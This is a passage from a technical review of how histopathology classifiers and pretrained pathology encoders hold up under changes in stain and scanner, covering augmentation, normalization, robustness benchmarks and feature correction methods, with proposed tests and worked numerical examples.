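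Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since Hong reports accuracy and the 2019 comparison used AUC. Stronger jitter may keep the scores on the correct side of the threshold without improving the ranking that AUC measures. Hong's light jitter may also be weaker than the 2019 version if it lacks the changes in brightness and contrast. Chance may also contribute, since both of Hong's jitter results vary by about 7 points between runs.

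But these explanations don't account for the result of Gao and colleagues. Their mild jitter, which had no brightness step, reached 90.5% accuracy on the same hospital, about 10 points more than Hong's light jitter. Their ordinary training did about as well as Hong's, so better training overall is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tuning the jitter strength on hospital 1 may have helped. Gao and colleagues also found that the learning rate changed how methods compared on the old and new hospitals, so they used the same rate for every method.

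CASA's 93.9% is only 3.4 points above that result. Comparisons between papers are unreliable, but a 10-point difference between two implementations of mild jitter is almost twice CASA's lead over strong jitter. A careful test would therefore tune the jitter as thoroughly as it tunes CASA.

Some of CASA's gain may also come from normalization. CASA needs a reference stain matrix to measure how far a stain vector deviates, and if it also uses that matrix to unmix or rebuild images, it partly normalizes them. Macenko normalization alone scored 14 points above ordinary training in Hong's table. In 2019, adding it to strong jitter slightly raised the AUC at both Utrecht and LabPON. If CASA does normalize images, a fair comparison would be jitter combined with normalization.

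All CASA scores come from Hong's own runs. Anyone repeating them would have to choose the missing step sizes, and could add a few experiments to find which part of the method produces the result.

| Additional experiment | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Random draws from CASA's stain family and budget | Whether the search is better than random sampling |
| The worst of ten random draws | Whether following the gradient is worth the trouble |
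| CASA with budgets of 5° and 0.3 | Whether the calculated budget is better than a modest one |
| CASA's unmixing and rebuilding with no color change | How much the reference matrix contributes |
| Strong jitter with Macenko normalization | Whether existing methods can match CASA |

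## Testing whether stain robustness carries over to real scanners and laboratories

A high score at hospital 2 doesn't prove that robustness to simulated recolorings carried over to a real laboratory, because the training may have improved the classifier in some other way. To check whether the robustness carried over, a developer has to test the same classifiers on both simulated and real stain changes and compare the gains.

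### A transfer test in steps

1. Choose one perturbation family and one budget, such as the six stain parameters with limits based on measured slides.
2. Train the same network in three ways: plainly, with random recolorings from the budget, and with the worst recoloring in it. Keep the patches, the number of weight updates and all other augmentation the same. Use at least ten random starts for each version.
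3. Choose every setting, including the decision threshold, using slides from the training laboratories only. Then freeze them.
4. Measure the error on new slides from the training laboratories, first unchanged and then with random recolorings from the budget.
5. Find the worst recoloring of each slide with a grid and random draws, so that all three classifiers face an equally thorough search. Apply one recoloring to the whole slide, because a laboratory doesn't stain each patch separately.
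6. Scan the same glass slides on other scanners and measure the error again.
7. Cut neighboring sections from the same tissue blocks, have other laboratories stain them, and scan them all on the original scanner.
8. Measure the error on slides from several unseen laboratories.

The gain of training method $m$ on a set of test images $t$ is

$$G_m(t) = E_{\text{plain}}(t) - E_m(t)$$

where $E$ is the error rate. The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

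| Test images | Plain training | Random recoloring | Worst-case recoloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original slides | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Random recolorings | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Worst recoloring in the budget | 55% | 30% | 12% |
| Same slides, other scanners | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Restained neighboring sections | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| Unseen laboratories, average | 24% | 16% | 17% |

Some robustness carries over here, since training with either kind of perturbation reduces error on the other scanners by 6 points. Worst-case training beats random training by 18 points on the worst recolorings but has no advantage on real slides. The developer should therefore use random recoloring, which takes less compute.

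Each comparison isolates something different.

| Comparison | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random and worst-case training | How training picks the recoloring | The value of the search, which Hong's comparison can't show |
| Original and rescanned slides | Color, focus, sharpening, compression | The scanner |
| Original and restained sections | Dyes, staining routine, some of the cells | Mostly the staining |
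| Training and unseen laboratories | All of these, plus cutting, patients and often labeling | No single cause |

The rescanned slides can also show how much of the scanner's effect the stain family can reproduce. Because both scans show the same tissue, a program can align them and find the six parameters that best turn the first scan into the second. Suppose the error is 6% on the first scan, 12% on the first scan recolored with those parameters, and 16% on the real second scan. The stain family then accounts for 6 of the 10 added percentage points, and the other 4 come from differences it can't reproduce, such as focus.

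Restained sections need a baseline because neighboring sections don't contain exactly the same cells. The developer should also have the home laboratory stain two neighboring sections, then measure how often the classifier's predictions for them differ.

Testing the same slides on two scanners also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of 400 slides correctly on one scanner and 88% of 400 on another. The standard error of the 2-point difference would be 2.2 points if each scanner had a different set of slides, but 1.1 points if both had the same slides and 14 changed from right to wrong while 6 changed from wrong to right.

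The test uses the same network throughout because comparing different networks can't isolate the effect of a training method. Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pretrained pathology encoders for robustness to eleven simulated perturbations and for generalization to dissimilar data. The encoders beat older convolutional networks on both. The two kinds of robustness may be related, but the encoders also differ from the older networks in size, design and training data.

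*MorphGen* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports better accuracy at unseen institutions and better resistance to stain changes and adversarial attacks. But its method combines image augmentation, outlines of the nuclei, a loss that pairs each patch with its outlines, and weight averaging. Any of these could have improved accuracy at the unseen institutions independently of stain robustness.

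### 306 classifiers under simulated stains

Schoenpflug and colleagues carried out the largest test within a stain family. Their classifiers detect microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that affects how doctors treat colorectal cancer. They trained 300 classifiers, 100 for each of three pretrained encoders (UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2), on slides from 591 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas. They varied the random initialization, the data split and the institutions included to imitate the variety of classifiers a hospital might be offered. They also tested six public classifiers.

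All 306 classifiers then scored slides from the 738 SurGen patients, first unchanged and then recolored to four reference conditions from PLISM. Two conditions changed only the stain intensities and two changed only the stain vectors. The AUC changes below are in points of 0.01.

| Condition | Reference value | Median change in AUC | Largest drop | Classifiers that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
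| Original slides | | | | 65 |
| Pale | Hematoxylin 0.68, eosin 0.63 | −0.50 | 4.50 | 30 |
| Dark | Hematoxylin 3.22, eosin 2.02 | +0.12 | 4.36 | 127 |
| Distinct dye colors | 15.9° apart | −0.07 | 3.17 | 51 |
| Similar dye colors | 5.0° apart | −0.57 | 7.78 | 33 |

On the original slides, the classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured robustness as the difference between a classifier's highest and lowest AUC across the five conditions. This difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The typical classifier's AUC changed little, but a few classifiers had large drops.

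Measuring this range can help a hospital choose between classifiers with similar AUCs. Ten classifiers had an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03. Their AUCs were all between 0.902 and 0.911, but the seven that used UNI2-h had ranges of 0.009 to 0.013, compared with 0.020 to 0.024 for the other three. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected the ten classifiers using the same patients used to calculate the figures.

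Oddly, 127 classifiers did best on the dark slides and only 65 on the originals. One possible reason is that the protocol normalizes the slides as well as darkening them. To reach a hematoxylin intensity of 3.22, it multiplies the palest slide's hematoxylin by 5.6 and the darkest slide's by only 1.04. All slides then have the same intensity, which may make them easier to rank. A real laboratory with darker staining would still produce some paler and some darker slides. Multiplying every slide by the same factor would imitate that better and might produce larger drops in performance.

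Some of the change in AUC may also occur because rebuilding the image removes nearly all of its off-plane remainder. Rebuilding each slide with its own stain values would measure this effect.

The correlation between AUC on the original slides and the range across conditions is −0.22 in the paper's abstract (95% confidence interval −0.34 to −0.11) but −0.28 in its results section (−0.39 to −0.17). The second value is the better one to cite because, according to the results section, it covers all 306 classifiers. Both intervals are about as wide as expected for 300 classifiers, so neither value comes from a small subset. The abstract's value may leave out the six public classifiers or come from an earlier draft, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

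Which value is used hardly affects the conclusion, since AUC explains about 5% of the variation in the range with one and 8% with the other. The correlation is negative and a smaller range means a steadier classifier, so more accurate classifiers tended to be slightly more robust. The relationship was stronger among the UNI2-h classifiers (−0.51) and unclear among those using H-Optimus-1 (−0.14).

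Schoenpflug and colleagues trained their 300 classifiers without stain augmentation or normalization, so the study can't show whether training on recolored images helps, either within the family of simulated stains or on real slides. But it does rank encoders under simulated stains, and we can compare that ranking with rankings from real stains.

### Why Virchow2 ranks differently in different tests

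Schoenpflug and colleagues found Virchow2 less robust than UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1. This surprised them because earlier rankings based on real medical centers had favored Virchow2. One of those rankings, in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), uses an index that is high when an encoder groups patches by tissue class rather than by center.

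Slides that were physically restained and rescanned give a similar ranking to the simulation, which is some evidence that the simulation is realistic. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports the center-based index together with a matching test on PLISM, in which the encoder has to find the same spot of tissue among 256 patches from another scanner or another staining.

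| Encoder | Center-based index | Correct match, other scanner | Correct match, other staining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 85.4% | 69.6% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 97.8% | 83.0% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 93.9% | 76.1% |

Virchow2 has the highest index but comes last in both matching tests. The comparison isn't exact, because Schoenpflug and colleagues used the successor to H-optimus-0.

The most likely explanation is that the index and the matching test measure different things. If an encoder separates tumor from normal tissue very clearly, a change of scanner can move a patch's embedding a long way without bringing it close to the wrong class. The index then stays high, but the patch may no longer match its copy from the other scanner. Predicting microsatellite instability may depend on fine features that such a shift disturbs, though nobody has tested this for Virchow2.

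Robustness also depends on the classifier trained on top of the encoder. One of the public classifiers ranked among the top three for both AUC and robustness, even though it uses CTransPath, an older encoder that did poorly in the center-based ranking. Its developers had trained it on more than 13,000 patients from 16 groups, and Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest that such training can compensate for a sensitive encoder. The Virchow2 classifiers also had the lowest median AUC of the three groups, 0.856, and the less accurate ones tended to be less robust, which could explain part of their poor result.

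Magnification is a less likely explanation. Schoenpflug and colleagues used patches at one micrometer per pixel, roughly 10× magnification. Virchow2's training included 10× images, while UNI2-h was trained at 20×, so this magnification should have favored Virchow2.

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 encoders on breast cancer slides rescanned on five scanners. Virchow2 was among the worst at keeping the same slides close together on every scanner, while UNI2-h ranked near the bottom on a different measure, how far a slide's features moved between scanners. A developer therefore can't pick a robust encoder from one ranking, and should test the encoder with the classifier that will use it.

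### The same slides on several scanners

Early results suggested that a change of scanner could greatly reduce a classifier's performance. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained detectors of dividing cells on breast cancer images from a competition with 200 tumors and four scanners. The average F1 was 0.683 when detectors were tested on the scanner they were trained on, and 0.325 when they were trained on a single other scanner. The competition used different tumors for each scanner, so differences between tumors may also have contributed to the gap.

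A classifier can score low on a new scanner for reasons other than unfamiliar colors. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), which tests networks that outline tumors, every network did worst on the same scanner, even though all had trained on its images. That scanner may record less useful detail. Training a classifier on images from the new scanner shows roughly what score is achievable there, and a robust classifier shouldn't be expected to do much better.

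Changing the scanner sometimes has little effect on performance. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* tests one network on the same group of slides digitized by five scanners. Its average Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true tumor outlines, ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6%. Outlining a whole tumor may depend less on fine color and texture than recognizing a dividing cell does, but the networks and training data also differ between these studies.

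*AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* found a similarly small effect of changing scanners in 289 patients from Erlangen. Classifiers using the UNI encoder reached an AUC of 0.751 on one scanner and 0.755 on the other. Macenko normalization lowered these to 0.682 and 0.694, a much larger change than the difference between scanners.

A classifier's scores can change between scanners even when its AUC does not. Thiringer and colleagues collected 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital and scanned each slide on five scanners. They trained classifiers on a separate US collection to predict tumor grade and three markers used to choose treatment. For most encoders, AUC stayed similar across scanners, although one lower-magnification scanner gave consistently worse results for grade. The predicted probabilities still shifted systematically between scanners.

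The study also measured how often a classifier gave a patient the same label on all the scanners. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and the task. If half the predictions are positive, a kappa of 0.85 means that two scanners give the same answer for 92.5% of patients, and a kappa of 0.4 means 70%. Two of the five devices were the same Hamamatsu model and gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the larger differences come from the scanner model and not from random variation between scans.

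A result from Filiot and colleagues helps to explain how AUC can stay stable while the probabilities move. When they plotted H-Optimus-0's features for PLISM patches from seven scanners, the clouds of points had similar shapes but different positions. To a first approximation, changing the scanner adds the same vector $b$ to every patch's features $z$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the score before conversion to a probability becomes

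$$w^\top(z+b) = w^\top z + w^\top b$$

The last term is the same for every patch, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it can change the predicted class. Suppose it equals −1 and three patients had probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 on the old scanner. On the new one, their probabilities are 0.77, 0.36 and 0.14, so at a threshold of 0.5 the middle patient changes from positive to negative. The classifiers that Thiringer and colleagues trained combine patches in a more complicated way, so this example only approximates what happened with them.

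The plots compare the probabilities from different scanners with each other, but not with the patients' diagnoses. They therefore show that the probabilities differ between scanners, but not which scanner's probabilities are more accurate.

Other encoders show the same sensitivity. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that slide features clustered by scanner for all five encoders it tested, and proposed a remedy called ScanGen.

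### Sarcomas stained in many hospitals

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, built a dataset that could be used for most of the transfer test. They studied 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumor, including sarcomas and tumors that resemble them. For each kind, they cut neighboring sections from one tissue block and sent an unstained section to each of 30 British hospitals. Each hospital stained its sections in its usual way and returned them. The researchers then scanned the slides on three scanners, which produced 1,243 images.

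The images' estimated stain vectors clustered mainly by scanner, not by the hospital that stained the slides. This is a problem for augmentation that changes only the amounts of dye. But the three scanners each came from a different maker, and scanners of the same make might have differed less.

The researchers used the restained slides to plot colors and encoder features, but the article doesn't report classification accuracy on them. The images are public, so others could measure it. With only one tumor of each kind, overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a classifier that misclassifies a tumor on one hospital's slide may do so on the slides from all 30. Counting how often the predicted diagnosis changes between hospitals would be more informative.

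Chai and colleagues tested accuracy on 813 other slides. They trained classifiers on slides from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in London, then compared accuracy on new slides from that hospital with accuracy on slides from 74 institutions. All the slides came from the same make of scanner. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

| Model | Training hospital | 74 institutions |
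|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-50, no pathology pretraining | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The large drop for the ResNet-50 suggests that pretraining on pathology images helps a lot. But the two test sets differ in more than staining, because the slides also come from different patients and most came from hospitals that had prepared the tissue themselves. About one in nine slides in the multi-institution collection had been stained at the training hospital, so the measured drop is a little smaller than it would be at outside hospitals alone.

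Adding 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training set significantly improved accuracy for four of the seven models, including UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5. The test laboratories no longer count as unseen after this change. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new stain colors, because the extra slides enlarged the training set by 14% and added new examples of two diagnoses that the classifiers had often missed. Adding 121 slides from the training hospital instead, with the same mix of diagnoses, would have separated the effect of stain color from these other effects.

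The scanner experiment is better controlled. Chai and colleagues scanned eight slides per diagnosis on all three scanners, trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images, and tested them all on images from the Aperio scanner. UNI-v2 and TITAN did well whichever scanner supplied the training images. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and the ResNet-50 did noticeably worse when the training images came from a different scanner.

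Many of the training slides came from the same collection as the test slides, so some slides may have been in both sets. If so, the Aperio-trained classifier's training data included the exact test images of those slides, while the other classifiers' training data included only different scans of them. That would exaggerate the effect of changing scanners.

Thiringer and colleagues measured how well predictions agreed across five test scanners, and found those of CONCH-v1.5 among the steadiest. Chai and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by training on a different scanner from the one used for testing. Their results for CONCH-v1.5 seem to conflict, but a classifier can give the same answer on five scanners it wasn't trained on and still be less accurate than one trained on the test scanner.

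### Errors that make transfer look better or worse

With only one test hospital, it is hard to tell whether a method is better or just lucky. If two methods are equally good on average, each has a 50% chance of winning at one hospital, but only a 1 in 32 chance of winning at all five if five independent hospitals are used. Results should also be reported for each hospital, because a method can have a good average and still fail completely at one of them.

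Tuning a classifier on slides from the test laboratory makes it seem to transfer better than it does. In *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019), three laboratories with different scanners each supplied about 520 slides before the test, and the developers used 80% of these to fine-tune the system. This is a sensible way to install a classifier in a hospital, but the results on the 13,537 test slides are weak evidence of how the system would perform at a laboratory that supplies no slides in advance.

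Choosing among saved versions of a network is also tuning. The contrastive fine-tuning paper selected the versions that scored highest on the center-based index. It acknowledges that the improvement in that index is therefore "not an independent finding" and relies on other benchmarks to show that the method is useful.

Differences between training runs can be larger than the effect under study, even with a fixed encoder. Among the 100 UNI2-h classifiers that Schoenpflug and colleagues trained, the middle half had AUCs from 0.860 to 0.892 on the same unchanged slides. This 3.2-point spread is more than five times the largest median effect of any simulated stain. Comparing a single classifier trained normally with a single one trained for robustness could therefore show a false gain or hide a real one. The 100 classifiers were also trained on different sets of patients, so varying only the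 random initialization might give a smaller spread.

A different case mix can change accuracy even when the images look the same. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of tumor patches and correctly rejects 80% of normal ones. Its accuracy is 87.5% if half the patches contain tumor, but 81.5% if only a tenth do. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem, but the detection rate can still fall if one hospital has more difficult tumors. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tests changes in image appearance and in the mix of cancer grades separately, which helps show which one causes a drop in performance.

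AUC makes transfer look better than it is if the hospital will use a fixed threshold. The results for the 306 classifiers are all AUCs, so some classifiers that appear steady may still give many patients a different label when the stain changes. Schoenpflug and colleagues recommend also measuring shifts in the scores. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) plots both ranking performance and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities (calibration) for three Scandinavian hospitals.

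Accuracy at a frozen threshold can drop at a new hospital because the scores have shifted, even if the classifier still ranks the slides correctly. In that case, a small set of labeled slides from the hospital may be enough to correct the threshold. Reporting both AUC and accuracy helps distinguish a classifier that only needs a new threshold from one that can no longer detect the disease.

A classifier can also look robust because it distinguishes very little. In the study by Thiringer and colleagues, a network trained only on ordinary photographs had the smallest shift in a slide's representation between scanners. But it also placed all the slides close together and was poor at matching scans of the same slide from different scanners. Its predictions for the marker HER2 agreed fairly well across scanners, probably because only 8.8% of patients were positive, so mostly predicting "negative"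 was enough to produce agreement.

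## Classifiers built on large pretrained pathology encoders

Training on recolored patches can adjust a network's first layers, which respond directly to color. In the usual slide classifier in 2026, these layers stay fixed because the developer freezes a large encoder pretrained by someone else and trains only a small model on its output.

### The frozen-encoder pipeline

Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification*, set out the steps.

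1. Cut the slide into patches, usually between 1,000 and 10,000 at about 10× magnification.
2. Run each patch through the encoder and store the resulting list of numbers, its features.
3. Combine the features of all patches into one list for the slide. The simplest way is to average them. A common alternative, attention, learns to give some patches more weight than others.
4. Feed the combined features to a linear classifier, which returns the label.

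With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the combining step and $h$ for the classifier, the prediction for a slide with patches $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\hat y = h_\theta\big(g_\theta(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))\big)$$

Training changes only $\theta$, the weights of $g$ and $h$. The encoder therefore processes each patch once, and the developer can try many small models on the stored features.

Random recoloring requires much more computation, because every recolored patch needs its own pass through the encoder. A slide with 5,000 patches takes 5,000 passes without recoloring, but 150,000 with a fresh recoloring in each of 30 training rounds. Wölflein and colleagues limited the number of passes by storing a fixed set of 27 altered versions of each patch along with the original, which still takes 140,000 passes for a slide of that size. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* points out that developers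 who have only the features can't recolor or normalize the images.

### Why recoloring has less effect

Recoloring the training images can't change a frozen encoder. It can only change how much weight the small model gives to each feature.

Suppose a feature is +1 for tumor and −1 for normal tissue, and recoloring shifts it at random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A least-squares classifier that puts weight $w$ on this feature has an average loss of

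$$(w-1)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

If the encoder responds strongly to color ($\sigma = 1$), recoloring halves the weight, and the classifier relies more on other features. If pretraining has already made the feature stable under recoloring ($\sigma = 0.1$), the weight is 0.99, and training on recolored patches produces almost the same classifier as training on the originals.

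Wölflein and colleagues tested feature stability by comparing the features of 100,000 colorectal patches before and after Macenko normalization. With Lunit-DINO, an encoder pretrained on pathology slides, the features moved but mostly stayed within the cluster for their tissue type. With an encoder of the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs, the features of some patches hardly moved, while others moved into the cluster of a different tissue. The median shift was similar for both encoders, so comparing medians alone would have missed this difference.

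They then trained thousands of classifiers on nine slide-level tasks, such as predicting gene mutations, and tested them on slides from sources not used in training. For each of 14 encoders, they compared 45 classifiers trained with Macenko normalization and 45 trained without it. They found no clear difference in AUC for any encoder. Random flips and rotations also made no clear difference, and neither did drawing at random from all 27 altered versions. Changing the encoder had a much larger effect, with an average AUC 0.11 higher for UNI than for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

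This is good evidence that color methods matter less in this pipeline, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. The reported intervals describe the spread of individual differences between classifiers, so a consistent gain of about a point could go unnoticed. The random draws also mixed color changes with rotations, warping and other alterations, so stain jitter was never tested by itself.

Normalization didn't clearly help the encoders trained on photographs either, although it made their features jump between clusters, so steady features can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the jumps of individual patches largely cancel out when the model combines thousands of patches. That would also explain why normalizing each patch separately did no worse than normalizing the whole slide, even though patches with few nuclei can produce bad estimates. A classifier that labels single patches wouldn't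 have this protection.

Patch-level results are nevertheless high. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports scores on a dataset labeled "wilds", probably Camelyon17-WILDS. With a linear classifier on frozen features and no color method, six of seven encoders had an F1 between 95.8% and 98.9%. All six scores are higher than Hong's 93.9% accuracy with worst-case training. F1 and accuracy are close when the classes are balanced, so the scores are comparable if the test patches come from hospital 2 and no encoder saw these public slides during pretraining.

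A linear classifier on the seventh encoder, Virchow2, reached only 89.8%. A nearest-neighbor classifier on the same features reached 97.6%, so the features do separate tumor from normal tissue. The linear classifier was also badly calibrated, which suggests that its output scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

Color methods help more when the label is linked to the hospital in the training data. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tests encoders on CAMELYON16, an earlier lymph-node collection, while gradually strengthening this link. Macenko normalization was better than Reinhard normalization at keeping classifiers from using hospital color differences to predict the label. Classifiers still relied heavily on the color differences that remained after Reinhard normalization.

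### PathoROB's robustness index

Pretraining doesn't remove information about the hospital from the features. Kömen and colleagues could identify the medical center of most patches from the features of every encoder they tested, according to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 tissue classes from 34 centers in three datasets. Its robustness index is the center-based index from the earlier comparison of Virchow2 with other encoders.

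For each patch, the program finds the $k$ patches with the most similar features. It then counts two kinds of neighbor. $SO$ is the number with the same class from another center, and $OS$ is the number with another class from the same center. The robustness index is

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

Take a tumor patch from hospital A with 11 neighbors:

| Neighbor | Number | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
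| Tumor, hospital A | 5 | |
| Tumor, other hospital | 4 | $SO$ |
| Normal, hospital A | 1 | $OS$ |
| Normal, other hospital | 1 | |

The index for this patch is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The benchmark adds up the counts over all patches before dividing. If a second patch has no $SO$ neighbors and two $OS$ neighbors, the index for both together is 4/(4+3) = 0.57. A patch whose neighbors are all tumor patches from its own hospital adds nothing to either count.

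Averaged over the three datasets, the index is 0.47 for Phikon-v2, 0.76 for UNI2-h and 0.86 for Virchow2. Phikon-v2 scored only 0.02 on the CAMELYON patches, yet a nearest-neighbor classifier using its features had a balanced accuracy of 95.5% on them. About 94% of neighbors had the right class, but almost all came from the same hospital as the patch being classified. The published figures imply that fewer than 0.2% of the neighbors were patches of the same class from another hospital. The features work well as long as the classifier has labeled examples from the hospital where it is used, but the low index suggests that they may not work elsewhere.

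The value also depends on the dataset's makeup. With two equally large classes and two equally large centers, random features score 0.5, but with two classes and five centers they score 0.8. An index computed on local slides therefore shouldn't be compared with published values. An earlier index, from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), uses a different scale, on which a value above 1 means cancer type outweighs the medical center. Virchow2 was the only encoder to exceed 1.

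*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another measure, CRoMa, and finds that 20 encoders rank in a similar order on three datasets, with a correlation of about 0.90. Bigger encoders are not reliably more robust. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that mid-sized encoders such as UNI2 and Virchow2 withstood simulated image changes at least as well as larger ones.

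### Correcting the features after the encoder

The plots by Filiot and colleagues suggested that a change of scanner mostly adds the same vector to every patch's features. If so, subtracting each scanner's or hospital's average features should remove the difference. ComBat, a statistical method from genetics, does something similar and also makes the spread of the features similar across scanners or hospitals.

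*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat with six encoders, four datasets and two ways of combining patches. With ComBat, a score reflecting both performance and robustness fell in 34 of the 48 combinations and rose in 14, for an average change of −0.63 points.

One possible reason is that a hospital's average features depend on its patients as well as its scanner. Suppose a feature is +1 for tumor and −1 for normal tissue, and 80% of patches at hospital A are tumor but only 20% at hospital B. The averages are then +0.6 at A and −0.6 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average from its own patches moves A's tumor patches to 0.4 and B's normal patches to −0.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.8. ComBat is designed to preserve known biological differences, but it can't use the diagnosis of a new slide to do this.

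ScanGen, the remedy in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, avoids this problem by comparing scans of the same tissue. It adds a small trainable network after the frozen encoder. With $d$ for the cosine distance between two sets of features after this network, the extra loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,d(\text{same specimen, two scanners})^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(0,\; r-d(\text{two specimens, same scanner})\big)^2$$

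The first term pulls two scans of one specimen together. The second pushes different specimens from one scanner apart until their distance reaches $r$, which was about 1. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by giving every slide the same features. The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.12 and 0.21, so most of the weight was on the first term.

The ScanGen researchers scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners. They used 54 for training with this loss, 45 to choose settings and 224 for testing. The classifier was trained on 1,144 public slides to predict mutations in the gene EGFR. The table shows its AUC and how much its scores vary between scanners, measured as the standard deviation of a patient's scores divided by their average.

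| Encoder | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen | Variation without | Variation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Both measures improved for all five encoders, and the classifiers without ScanGen had the same extra network, so the network's size can't explain the gain. But the variation measure is hard to interpret because it uses scores that haven't been converted to probabilities, and these can be close to zero. A patient with scores of 0.3 and −0.1 on two scanners has a variation of 2, while one with scores of 3.2 and 2.8 has a variation of 0.07, although the scores differ by 0.4 in both cases. Adding 1 to every score would lower the first patient's variation to 0.18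 without making the scanners agree any better. Counting the patients whose predicted label changes between scanners would be clearer.

The tests with fewer training scanners are the most useful for a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner. Training on three types still reduced the variation across all six by 27%, and the benefit leveled off at five. Combinations with two similar Leica Aperio models tended to help least, so a developer with a limited budget would do better to choose scanners that differ as much as possible. ScanGen doesn't address staining, since the researchers stained each specimen only once, and its extra network must be retrained for each diagnostic task.

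### Fine-tuning the encoder itself

A developer can also fine-tune the encoder so that every classifier built on it benefits. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their mean PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Afterwards, Phikon-v2's features for the CAMELYON hospitals, which had contributed no images to the fine-tuning, clustered by tumor and normal tissue instead of by hospital.

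They also investigated why subtracting an average isn't enough. Using 480 tissue samples scanned on five scanners, they matched patches from different scanners by their features at each layer of H-Optimus-0. Before fine-tuning, matching became accurate only in the last few layers. After fine-tuning, it reached the same accuracy about eight layers earlier, and the final matching score rose from 0.91 to 0.99. Changes deep in the network therefore seem to have an effect that correcting its output can't reproduce.

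In ordinary use, the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in performance, a larger figure because it is based on the encoders' ranks.

More importantly, nobody else can repeat the procedure. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that, as of September 2026, the preprint had no method section and didn't describe the training data or the loss. We can't tell whether the encoders learned from real scans of the same tissue, synthetic recolorings, or both. Filiot and colleagues did release two of the ten fine-tuned encoders, Phaet and Mascaret.

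The contrastive fine-tuning paper introduces and fully describes SPECTRA, a method that trains small adapters inside the encoder on matching PLISM patches from 16,278 tissue locations. The adapters amount to less than 5% of the encoder's weights. The researchers held out two scanners and three stainings, which left 50 of PLISM's 91 scanner-staining combinations for training and 41 for testing.

At each step, the program picks two combinations and 900 locations. For a patch in the first combination, it has to find the same location among the 900 patches in the second. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between location $i$ in the first and location $j$ in the second, the basic loss is

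$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/0.07)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}\exp(s_{ij}/0.07)}$$

The fraction is close to 1 when the correct patch is much more similar than all the others. For example, if the correct patch has a similarity of 0.8 and the two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.80 and the loss is 0.23. Raising the correct patch's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.06.

All 900 candidates share one scanner and one staining, so the encoder can't identify the right patch by its overall tint. It has to use tissue features that look the same in both versions. The full method applies this loss to two summaries of the patch and reweights wrong candidates from the same tissue type.

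The table compares the PathoROB index after the two kinds of fine-tuning and gives each encoder's score in the PLISM matching test with another staining.

| Encoder | Original index | Index, Filiot and colleagues | Index, SPECTRA | Correct match before SPECTRA | Correct match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
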